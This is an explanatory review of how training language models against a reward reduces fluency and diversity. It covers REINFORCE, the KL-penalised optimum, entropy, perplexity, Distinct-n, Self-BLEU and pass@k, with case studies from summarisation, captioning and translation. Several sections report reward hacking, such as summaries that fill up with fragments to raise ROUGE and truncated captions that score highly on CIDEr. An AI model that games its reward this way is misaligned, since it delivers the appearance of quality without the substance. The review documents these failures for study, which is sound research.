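# Loss of Fluency and Diversity in Language Models Optimised Against a Reward: The Evidence from 2015 to 2026

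## What counts as lost fluency and lost diversity, and how each is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and produces text by sampling from them. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large body of human writing. Many then train it further to produce text that gets a high score from a separate function. The score may count the words a text shares with a human-written answer. It may also come from a second model that predicts which of two texts people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied this training to summaries, captions, translation, dialogue, code, chat assistants and mathematical reasoning.

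Training a language model against a score usually raises the score, but in many experiments the text has also become less fluent, more repetitive or less varied. Any such loss can be called "degeneration". Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used the word in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck repeating itself. They got such output from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, without further training, by changing the rule for picking words from its probabilities. Showing that training against a score caused degeneration therefore requires a comparison with the same model before that training.

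Fluency is a property of a single text, and diversity is a property of a set of texts. A model can therefore lose all its diversity and remain fluent, for example by answering every request with the same well-formed sentence.

### Rewards and what training does with them

A model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product:

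$$\pi(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the sentence has probability 0.18, which is the three multiplied together. If there is a prompt, each token's probability also depends on it. Ordinary training minimises the negative logarithm of the text's probability on human writing (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). A model does this best when the probabilities it gives to texts roughly match how often people write them.

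A reward function r(x) gives a number to a whole text. Reward optimisation adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the average reward of the model's own outputs:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\,r(x)$$

In this setting researchers call the model the policy, and they call the model from which training started the reference model, written π₀.

Nobody can carry out that sum over all possible texts. REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round the difficulty because the slope of J is itself an average over samples:

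$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The trainer samples texts, scores them, and changes the parameters to raise each text's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Most implementations first subtract the average reward from each text's reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but the update now raises the log-probability of texts that score above the average and lowers it for those that score below.

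A toy model has only three possible outputs, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The model holds one adjustable number for each output and turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The expected push on each number is the output's probability times the gap between its reward and the current average reward. The average starts at 0.74, so A gets a push of +0.13, B gets +0.018 and C gets −0.148. Once the average passes 0.8, the push on B turns negative because A's reward is slightly higher, even though B's own reward has not changed.

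### The best policy, with and without a penalty

Where this ends is easy to derive. Let r* be the highest reward any output can get. Since the probabilities sum to one,

$$r^*-J(\theta)=\sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\,\big(r^*-r(x)\big)$$

No term on the right can be negative, so the sum is smallest when it is zero, which happens only when the policy gives zero probability to every output whose reward is below r*. The policy that maximises expected reward alone therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or divides it in any proportion among outputs that tie for the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They argue that it occurs because the objective treats the model as a means of choosing the best action, whereas a generative model is supposed to represent a whole range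 of texts.

This result describes the optimum. A real run stops after a limited number of steps, and the derivation does not show how close the run gets to that optimum. When the model is given prompts, the argument applies to each prompt separately, so the optimum is one fixed answer per prompt.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes an output than the reference model does. A weight β sets its price:

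$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x)]-\beta\sum_x\pi_\theta(x)\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The optimum follows from a rearrangement. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it into the objective gives J_β = β ln Z − β·KL(π_θ, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π* itself. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. No output that the reference model could produce ever falls to exactly zero (as long as rewards are finite), and outputs with equal rewards keep their old proportions to one another.

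For the toy model with β = 0.2, the unnormalised weights are 0.5·e⁵ = 74.2 for A, 0.3·e⁴ = 16.4 for B and 0.2 for C. Dividing by their sum, 90.8, gives the third row below.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
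| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Optimum, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 |

Going from β = 0.2 to no penalty raises the reward by 0.04 and eliminates the remaining entropy. The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β value from one paper therefore means little in another unless their rewards have the same scale.

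### Entropy and the two perplexities

The entropy in the table is the most direct measure of how spread out a model's probabilities are:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_x\pi(x)\ln\pi(x)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Exponentiating it gives an effective number of equally likely outputs, which in the example is 2.8 at the start, 1.6 at β = 0.2, and 1 after full collapse. Real text has too many possible outputs to list, so researchers estimate entropy from samples or average the entropy of the next-token distribution over many positions. Falling entropy means lost diversity, which is harmful when a request calls for varied answers, such as a poem, but welcome when it has one right answer, such as the capital of France.

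Perplexity converts the probabilities that a model q gives to a text of N tokens into an average per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_q(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

If q gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. "Perplexity" can refer to two different measurements, which differ in which model scores the text and who wrote it.

Held-out perplexity measures how well the policy predicts human text it was not trained on. If the policy gives each token of that text a probability of 0.25 before reward optimisation and 0.1 afterwards, its held-out perplexity rises from 4 to 10. A rise indicates damage because it means ordinary language has become less probable under the policy.

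Output perplexity instead uses a separate, fixed model to score text generated by the policy. If that model gives each token a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20, and if it gives each token 0.5, the perplexity is 2. A high value suggests garbled or very odd text. A low value is often not a sign of good text, because repetition also lowers perplexity. A phrase that has already occurred three times is extremely easy to predict a fourth time.

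Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several rules for choosing the next token, then measured perplexity with the same model. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Always choosing the most probable token lowered perplexity to 1.50, and 73.66% of those passages ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.28% of human ones. Sampling from the full distribution gave a perplexity of 22.73, with hardly any loops but a good deal of incoherence. They concluded that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that repetition varied almost linearly with the logarithm of perplexity, with excessive repetition when perplexity fell and incoherence when it rose. Output perplexity therefore needs to be compared with that of human text, and both models in a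 before-and-after comparison need to use the same rule, since changing the rule alone moved GPT-2's perplexity from 1.50 to 22.73.

Two models can have nearly the same output perplexity but very different held-out perplexity. *KEST* (Feng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) measured both on news text in a study of self-training, in which a model learns partly from labels and text it has produced itself. No reward was involved. The paper compared two reduced versions of its system, one that used machine-labelled articles and one that did not. Output perplexity was slightly better for the version without them, at 37.24 against 38.09. However, that version's held-out perplexity was 256.66, against 28.77 for the other, and its outputs resembled one another far more.

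In the toy model, the policy gives B and C zero probability after full collapse, so any human text containing B has infinite perplexity under it. The output measure doesn't reflect this loss because it is computed only on the policy's outputs, which are all A.

### Repetition and variety in the words themselves

Other measures need no probabilities and work by counting. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in the generated text divided by the total number:

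$$\text{Distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced this measure for dialogue systems that kept replying "I don't know". Two such replies contain six words, of which three are different, so Distinct-1 is 0.5. Five such replies bring it down to 0.2, and lower is worse. Li and colleagues divided by the number of words even for pairs, which differs slightly from the formula above. On Twitter conversations, their baseline system scored 0.023 for single words and 0.107 for pairs. A method that favoured replies specific to the message raised these scores to 0.051 and 0.270.

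Distinct-n depends heavily on the length of the text. A writer who keeps to the same 1,000 words has a Distinct-1 of 0.1 after 10,000 words and 0.01 after 100,000. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes an alternative statistic for texts of unequal length, but many experiments report Distinct-n, and their figures are safe to compare only when the texts are equally long. Random words also score very well. In the Twitter experiment, an older translation-based system had a Distinct-1 of 0.098, nearly double that of the best neural system, but a clearly lower score for overlap with human replies. Distinct-n also doesn't measure differences in meaning. Li and colleagues found that one technique produced "I haven't a clue" as an alternative to "I don't know".

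Where Distinct-n usually pools many outputs, a repetition rate looks inside one. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) defines it as the share of duplicate sequences in a single continuation:

$$\text{seq-rep-}n=1-\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

The nine words "go on and go on and go on and" contain six four-word sequences, only three of them different, so the rate is 0.5. Zero means no repetition, and a rise counts as damage. For the GPT-2 loop percentages quoted earlier, Holtzman and colleagues instead counted a passage as repetitive when it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three times or more. A model can score zero on either measure and still produce the same text every time.

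Self-BLEU catches that case. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned it inward and scored each generated text against all the others:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\ \{x_j: j\neq i\}\big)$$

Three outputs, "the cat sat down", "the cat sat up" and "a dog ran off", can be scored by counting only pairs of adjacent words. The first two each share two of their three pairs with another output, and the third shares none, so the average is 0.44. Three identical outputs would score 1, and a higher score means less diversity.

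Zhu and colleagues trained several generators on image captions. Plain next-word prediction had a Self-BLEU of 0.583, counting sequences of up to four words. SeqGAN, which uses REINFORCE with a reward from a classifier that tries to tell real captions from generated ones, had 0.670. A related system, LeakGAN, had the highest Self-BLEU, 0.848, and also the best ordinary BLEU against unseen human captions. Its captions could overlap the most with human text while varying the least because BLEU does not penalise low variety. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that a generator that repeats one reference sentence endlessly gets a BLEU score of 100%.

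Self-BLEU figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because papers use different numbers of reference texts and more references mean more chances of a match. Holtzman and colleagues compared each text with 4,999 others, while *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* used 999. Zhu and colleagues did not make clear how many they used. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) also reports a fault in the official code, which drew the tested texts and the reference texts from the same data only on the first evaluation.

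### Variety for one prompt and variety across prompts

All the counting measures depend on which outputs go into the pool. Let D be any measure of variety in a set. With M prompts and K answers to each, where y_{m,k} is the k-th answer to prompt m,

$$D_{\text{per-input}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}D\big(\{y_{m,1},\dots,y_{m,K}\}\big),\qquad D_{\text{across-input}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}D\big(\{y_{1,k},\dots,y_{M,k}\}\big)$$

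Suppose diversity is measured as the share of different answers in a set, and two models each answer two prompts twice. The first model says "red" both times to the first prompt and "blue" both times to the second. Its per-input diversity is 0.5, the lowest value possible with two answers, and its across-input diversity, measured over one answer from each prompt, is 1. The second model says "red" and then "blue" to both prompts, so its per-input diversity is 1 and its across-input diversity is 0.5. A fall in either measure is a loss of diversity. A model that maximises expected reward alone is predicted to have low per-input diversity. Low across-input diversity means that the model gives much the same answer whatever the prompt, and a good reward should score this low unless one answer suits every prompt.

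For questions with checkable answers a simple per-input measure is available, namely the number of different final answers in k attempts, which *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses. The same paper treats pass@k, for k above 1, as a sign of diversity. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimator, for n samples of which c are correct:

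$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k samples that contain no correct one, and the final figure is an average over problems. With 200 samples and 50 correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is 0.948. The simpler formula, 1 − 0.75¹⁰, gives 0.944. The 2021 paper found that the simpler formula gives estimates that are consistently too low, by amounts that depend on n. This matters because n can differ between evaluations or even within one. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes an evaluation that drew 200 samples from openly available models and 20 from models behind a commercial interface.

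Pass@k can reveal a loss of diversity when it is averaged over several problems. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both average 0.5 at k = 1, but at k = 10 the first model reaches 0.999 while the second stays at 0.5. The pattern to look for after reward optimisation is therefore a rise at k = 1 together with a fall at large k. The measure is indirect, because a model that has memorised one correct solution to every problem gets a perfect score with no variety, and varied wrong answers do not raise the score.

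### Collapse, flawed rewards and poor exploration

Three different failures can produce a narrow or strange model, and accounts of reward optimisation often fail to distinguish them. The toy model illustrates each one. In distribution collapse, the rewards are correct and training finds the best output, A, but B disappears although it was nearly as good. In exploitation of a flawed reward, the scoring is wrong. If the reward function mistakenly gives a bad text, C, a reward of 2.0, the probability of C more than doubles, from 0.2 to 0.42, even at the optimum for β = 1. In poor exploration, training fails to find a good output. If A had started with a probability of one in a million, the trainer would probably never have sampled it, so REINFORCE could not have reinforced it and the policy would have settled on B.

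The three failures produce different measurements. In exploitation, the reward rises while human judgements fall. In poor exploration, the reward stalls below what is attainable. In pure collapse, the reward rises and each text is acceptable when read alone, and only the measures of variety deteriorate. Korbak and colleagues accept that the other two failures make collapse worse, but maintain that it is a separate problem. The derivation assumes neither an error in r nor a gap in the sampling, so it would still hold if the trainer sampled uniformly from every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

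They also say that collapse happens in practice, citing earlier reports from seven kinds of task, and describe its symptoms as lower fluency and lower diversity. The mathematics directly supports only the loss of diversity. If the reward is perfect, the one surviving output is presumably fluent. Fluent output disappears only if the reward is flawed, so that some disfluent text scores at least as well as the fluent alternatives, or if training goes wrong in some other way. (Held-out perplexity is an exception, since it rises sharply under any collapse.) So when an experiment produces garbled text, the reward function should be suspected before the objective.

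For many tasks, such as translation and summarisation, the user wants only one good output, so one may object that collapse is harmless there. Holtzman and colleagues draw a similar line between open-ended writing and tasks where the input tightly limits the output, and *Evaluation of Text Generation* notes that some tasks do not call for varied output. Korbak and colleagues raise the same objection and give two answers. First, a full distribution also provides a measure of the model's uncertainty, which tends to be well calibrated for larger models and is useful where mistakes are serious. Second, the single most probable output is often poor, and methods that draw on the whole distribution do better, for instance by choosing the translation that agrees best with many other samples, or the answer that most sampled chains of reasoning reach.

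The first answer holds whatever the quality of the reward, since a collapsed model assigns full probability to whatever it outputs. The second is weaker, because it is based on experience with models whose most probable output was not their best one. If a policy had collapsed onto the best translation, voting among its samples could not improve the result. The second answer does apply when the reward is only a rough measure of quality, as a count of words shared with a reference summary certainly is.

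## 2015–2018: summaries and captions trained on word-overlap scores

When researchers began to use word-overlap scores as rewards, those scores were already the standard way to judge summaries and captions. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures overlap with a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. CIDEr, a score for image captions, compares a caption with several written by people and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. Neither score measures whether a sentence is grammatical or complete.

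### Why researchers trained on the test score

Researchers had two complaints about next-word training. One was exposure bias, which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, credit to earlier work by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues. During training, the model predicts each word of a human-written text from the words before it, but in use it continues from words it has produced itself. An early mistake therefore gives it a context it never saw in training, which leads to more mistakes.

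The other complaint was that next-word training optimises for something other than the test score. It raises the probability of one particular human text, word by word. But Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) point out in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* that an article has many valid summaries. ROUGE allows for some differences in wording and sentence order, which next-word training does not.

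Ordinary gradient methods cannot optimise ROUGE or CIDEr, because the scores change in jumps when one word replaces another. REINFORCE can, because it uses only the score of each sampled text. It also addresses exposure bias, since the model trains on its own samples. Ranzato's group applied REINFORCE to overlap scores in 2015. The updates were noisy, so the group trained an additional component to estimate the expected reward and reduce the noise.

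Rennie and colleagues found a cheaper way to do this, which they called self-critical training. For each image the model produces two captions, one by sampling (yˢ) and one by always taking the most probable next word (ŷ, the "greedy" caption). The greedy caption's score serves as the baseline:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\big(r(y^s)-r(\hat y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^s)$$

If the greedy caption scores 0.7, a sample that scores 0.9 is weighted +0.2 and one that scores 0.4 is weighted −0.3. Training thus raises the probability only of captions that score higher than the greedy one. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, later got better results from a different baseline without extra computation, but summarisation researchers adopted the greedy version.

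On COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each, self-critical training with CIDEr as the reward raised the simplest model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3, and three other overlap scores also rose. When Rennie and colleagues instead rewarded METEOR, another overlap score, METEOR rose from 24.1 to 25.9 but CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5. They collected no human ratings, so the study does not establish whether people would have preferred the new captions.

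### Fragments that score well

An appendix to the same paper describes an early case of damage. Rennie and colleagues used a version of CIDEr with safeguards against gaming, but at first they left the end-of-sentence marker out of the calculation. Despite the safeguards, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" came to dominate the gains in the score. Once they counted the marker as a word, unfinished captions lost much of their reward, and they report that the problem disappeared completely.

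Paulus and colleagues found a similar problem with summaries and asked people to judge the results. They used CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with 287,113 examples for training and 11,490 for testing. They first trained a network to predict the next word, then continued with self-critical training, using ROUGE-L as the only reward. ROUGE-1 rose from 38.30 to 41.16 and ROUGE-L from 35.49 to 39.08.

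The human test used 100 randomly chosen articles. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which system had produced it. Readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. The model with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores had the worst human ratings on both measures.

The most common fault was a series of short, broken-off sentences towards the end. In the paper's example, about the racing driver Jenson Button, the summary opens with two good sentences copied almost word for word from the article. Fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "In 11 races." follow, and the summary ends with "In." and "And." separated by stray full stops. It had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the summary from the model trained on next-word prediction.

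Fragments can raise the score. Suppose the human summary is "Hamilton won the race in Bahrain". The sentence "Hamilton won in Bahrain" matches four of its six words and contains nothing else, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.67 and its ROUGE-L, the balanced average of the two, is 0.80. The output "Hamilton won. The race. In." matches five words, if punctuation doesn't count, and scores 0.91. It scores higher because the extra matching word raises recall and ROUGE-L doesn't penalise the broken syntax.

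ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward. Paulus and colleagues report that training on it produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

In the terms used earlier, this is exploitation of a flawed reward. The study cannot show whether the summaries also became less varied, because each system produced only one summary per article and the paper does not measure diversity. During testing, Paulus and colleagues prevented every system from using the same three-word sequence twice in a summary, so readability fell by 2.58 points even without that kind of repetition.

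### Mixing the reward with next-word prediction

Their remedy was to keep next-word training going alongside the reward:

$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\text{reward}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{next-word}}$$

Researchers at Google had already used a similar mixed loss for translation. The second term of the summarisation loss is the negative log-probability of the human summary. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the loss would be infinite if the policy only ever produced a single output of its own. Unlike this term, the KL penalty uses no human text.

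Paulus and colleagues set γ, the weight on the reward term, to 0.9984, which left a weight of 0.0016 for next-word prediction. Next-word prediction has more influence than these weights suggest, because the reward term is also multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is usually small. If a sampled summary scores 0.05 higher than the greedy summary on a scale from 0 to 1, its effective weight is about 0.05, compared with 0.0016 for the human summary. The updates from samples also vary in sign, while those from the human summary always move the model towards ordinary prose.

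The mixed model had a lower ROUGE-1 score (39.87) than the model trained on the reward alone, but it had the best human ratings of the three systems, at 7.04 for readability and 7.45 for relevance. Its readability rating was far above the reward-only model's 4.18. Its lead over plain next-word training was only about 0.3 on each scale, and the paper gives no significance test for it. The mixed model's summaries were still unreliable. In the racing example, its sentences are complete, but one describes Button as somebody's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article does not support.

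Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, repeated the experiment on the same news data with a different network. They also used a mixed loss, but this time it did not keep the summaries readable. With ROUGE-L as the reward, ROUGE-1 rose from 42.24 to 45.62, while readability, as rated by three English speakers on summaries of 50 articles, fell from 7.07 to 2.14. Relevance fell by less, and both falls were statistically significant. The summaries tended to begin sensibly and become nonsensical as they grew longer.

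| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues: next-word only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Same network, ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Same network, mixed loss with ROUGE-L | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| Scialom and colleagues: next-word only | 42.24 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| Same network, mixed loss with ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Same network, mixed loss with question-answering reward | 42.71 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

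The two sets of ratings come from different people, so only comparisons within a study are safe. It is also unclear why the mixture worked in one study and failed in the other. The balance between its two terms could well decide the outcome, but Scialom and colleagues explicitly state the value of γ only for their own rewards (0.5), not for the ROUGE-L model.

They responded by changing the reward. They removed names from sentences in the article and had a question-answering model try to recover them from the summary. A summary scored well if the model recovered the right names with high confidence, which is difficult when the summary is a string of fragments. They combined these scores with ROUGE-L, using weights fitted to the human ratings from the 2017 experiment. The resulting model's summaries were about as readable as the baseline's and significantly more relevant. When they weighted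 all the components equally instead, ROUGE-L counted for relatively more and readability dropped to 5.94.

Scialom and colleagues also used the 2017 ratings to check how well ROUGE-L predicts what people think of a summary. Its rank correlation was 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. A score that weakly related to readability leaves a model plenty of room to raise one without the other. (Fitting a reward to human ratings was a small step towards the preference models that later summarisation systems used.)

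### Video captions and the choice of reward

Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, applied the mixed loss to video captioning, with CIDEr as the reward. On a set of 10,000 videos with 20 human captions each, CIDEr rose from 44.6 to 51.0. Human judges then compared 250 pairs of captions, one from the reward-trained model and one from the baseline. In 92.8% of pairs, they could not tell which caption was more coherent. They chose the baseline in 4.0% and the reward-trained model in 3.2%, which was not a significant difference. They judged the reward-trained model's caption more relevant in 21.6% of pairs and the baseline's in 13.6%.

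So a model can improve its overlap score with no measurable loss of fluency. Pasunuru and Bansal attribute this to the next-word term in the loss. But their main experiments don't show how much damage the term prevented, because they include no model trained on the reward alone. Captions are also much shorter than news summaries, which leaves less room for the kind of late breakdown that Paulus and colleagues saw.

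The choice of reward mattered even with the mixed loss. Rewarding BLEU raised the BLEU score, but human judges rated the captions below the baseline's. Rewarding SPICE led the model to produce long, repetitive phrases. SPICE compares captions as graphs of objects, attributes and relations. Repeating a phrase probably adds no errors to the graph, which would explain why SPICE did not penalise repetition. Pasunuru and Bansal describe both failures but give no figures.

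CIDEr also gave high scores to some faulty captions. During training, Pasunuru and Bansal sampled the caption "a panda is eating some fried", which stops before its noun. Its CIDEr score was 256.8, the highest of the six misleading examples they list, because it matched every word but the last of the human caption, "a panda is eating some bamboo". They therefore subtracted a penalty whenever a separate model gave a low score for whether the human caption implied the generated one. The panda caption scored 0.14, low enough to incur the penalty. Judges found the resulting captions more relevant than those from plain CIDEr training, but in most pairs they again could not tell the two apart on coherence.

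Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* that using the test score as the training reward makes captions less readable. They restricted the model's choice of words with statistics on which short word sequences occur in ordinary language, and human judges found the resulting captions more readable.

### Ten samples, one caption

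The examples in Rennie and colleagues' paper hint at a loss of diversity. For one COCO photograph, their next-word models gave the words of "a white bird flying over a body of water" an average probability of about 0.63, which rose to about 0.98 after CIDEr training. Over nine words, that raises the probability of the whole caption from 1 or 2% to around 80%. Rennie and colleagues describe such changes as higher confidence, which is reasonable if the user wants a single caption, but they did not measure how much variety remained.

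Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, did. They had each of a range of models write ten captions for each of 5,000 COCO images, and devised a measure called Self-CIDEr to compare the captions within each set. It starts from a table of the CIDEr similarity between every pair of the m captions. If e₁ is the largest eigenvalue of that table, then

$$\text{Self-CIDEr}=-\log_m\frac{\sqrt{e_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{e_i}}$$

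The measure is 0 when all the captions are the same, because only one eigenvalue differs from zero, and 1 when no two captions have anything in common, because all the eigenvalues are equal. Two captions with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.66. The measure is calculated separately for each input. In a test with 100 images, it agreed with people's ratings of diversity somewhat better than a measure similar to Self-BLEU.

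When Wang and Chan trained captioning models on CIDEr, the captions sampled for an image were "almost always the same". For a photograph of a rainy street, one such model wrote "a group of people walking in the rain with umbrellas" ten times out of ten, giving a Self-CIDEr diversity score of 0. The five human captions scored 0.970. CIDEr training also reduced variety across images, sharply cutting the number of different words a model used over the whole test set.

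Some of the variety lost in CIDEr training consisted of faulty captions. For a photograph of a woman playing a video game, the next-word model had a Self-CIDEr diversity score of 0.905, higher than the 0.854 of the human captions, but one of its ten captions was "a holds with nintendo wii controller in hand". CIDEr training lowered the diversity score to 0.273 and raised the average similarity to human captions from 0.718 to 1.296. A mixed loss with a weight of 5 on the CIDEr reward gave intermediate scores of 0.808 for diversity and 0.944 for similarity, and larger weights increased similarity but reduced diversity. These figures are for a single image, but Wang and Chan plot the same trade-off for the full test set.

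This leaves open whether CIDEr training destroyed useful variety or only made the model more cautious. *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (Luo and Shakhnarovich, 2020) tested this by changing the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's word probabilities when it samples. At higher temperatures, the CIDEr-trained model produced more varied captions, but they were less accurate than equally varied captions from the next-word model. Training had therefore done more than sharpen the probabilities, because a higher temperature would have reversed that and restored the old balance of diversity and accuracy.

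The same held for every other sampling and search method they tried, and on a second set of photographs. One of their measures penalises wrong content anywhere in a set of captions, so the next-word model could not have scored better on it just by making more varied mistakes. Their explanation is that CIDEr training concentrates probability on very few words and leaves the rest poorly ranked, so sampling at a high temperature picks bad ones. They also found that lowering the next-word model's sampling temperature was a simple alternative to Wang and Chan's mixed loss for trading diversity against accuracy.

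Other researchers put diversity into the reward. *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process* (2019) scores a set of captions together for quality and variety, and reports high scores on both. More recent work has also moved away from matching the words of human captions. *CCCaption* (2026) uses two rewards, one for how many of the facts in an image the caption covers and one for how many of the caption's claims the image supports.

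## 2016–2021: translation systems trained on BLEU

Translation researchers judged their systems by BLEU, so they, like researchers in summarisation and captioning, had a reason to train on the test score. Google tried this on a large scale. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes networks trained first on next-word prediction, using 36 million sentence pairs for English to French, and then on a reward. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the researchers used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four tokens that a translation shares with the human reference, divides this count by the total number of such sequences in the translation (precision) and in the reference (recall), and takes the lower result. A short, safe fragment has low recall and a padded translation has low precision, so neither scores well. The training objective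 in this second stage also included next-word prediction, with a weight of 0.017 against 1 for the reward.

Reward training raised the BLEU score of single English-to-French models from 38.95 to 39.92 out of 100, but for English to German the score fell from 24.67 to 24.60. The researchers then combined eight English-to-French models into one system, which scored 40.35 without reward training and 41.16 with it. People rated both versions' translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The average was 4.46 without reward training and 4.44 with it, compared with 4.82 for human translations.

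The reward raised BLEU, but raters did not find the translations any better. The researchers suggested that 500 sentences might be too few, that a gain of 0.81 BLEU might be too small to notice, or that BLEU might not match what people value in a translation. They therefore left reward training out of their experiments on Google's production data. Quality did not collapse the way it did in the summaries of Paulus and colleagues. But the scale combined meaning and grammar in one rating, so a small gain in accuracy could have hidden a small loss of fluency.

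Changing how the system searched for translations achieved some of the BLEU gain without a reward. When the system searched by probability alone, reward training raised BLEU on the development data from 30.3 to 32.0. When the search also corrected for length and favoured translations that covered the whole source sentence, reward training raised BLEU only from 31.4 to 32.2.

### Minimum risk training

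*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) adapted a different method, which had been used in older statistical systems. "Risk" means expected loss, so if the loss is negative BLEU, minimising the risk is the same as maximising the average reward, and the ideal policy is the same.

The difference from REINFORCE lies in the estimate. For each source sentence, the method collects a set S of sampled translations, rescales their probabilities to sum to one within the set, and maximises the average reward under the rescaled probabilities:

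$$Q(y)=\frac{P_\theta(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}P_\theta(y')^{\alpha}},\qquad \tilde R=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,r(y)$$

Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta\tilde R=\alpha\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y)$$

where r̄ is the average reward under Q. The translations in the set therefore compete with one another. If three of them have equal weight and score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the update favours the first and counts against the other two. REINFORCE without a baseline would reinforce all three, because all three rewards are positive.

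The exponent α controls how much the original probabilities matter. Shen and colleagues set it to 0.005, which gives them almost no effect. A translation 1,000 times as probable as another in the set gets only 1.035 times its weight. Rare translations therefore have far more influence than under REINFORCE, but only if the model samples them.

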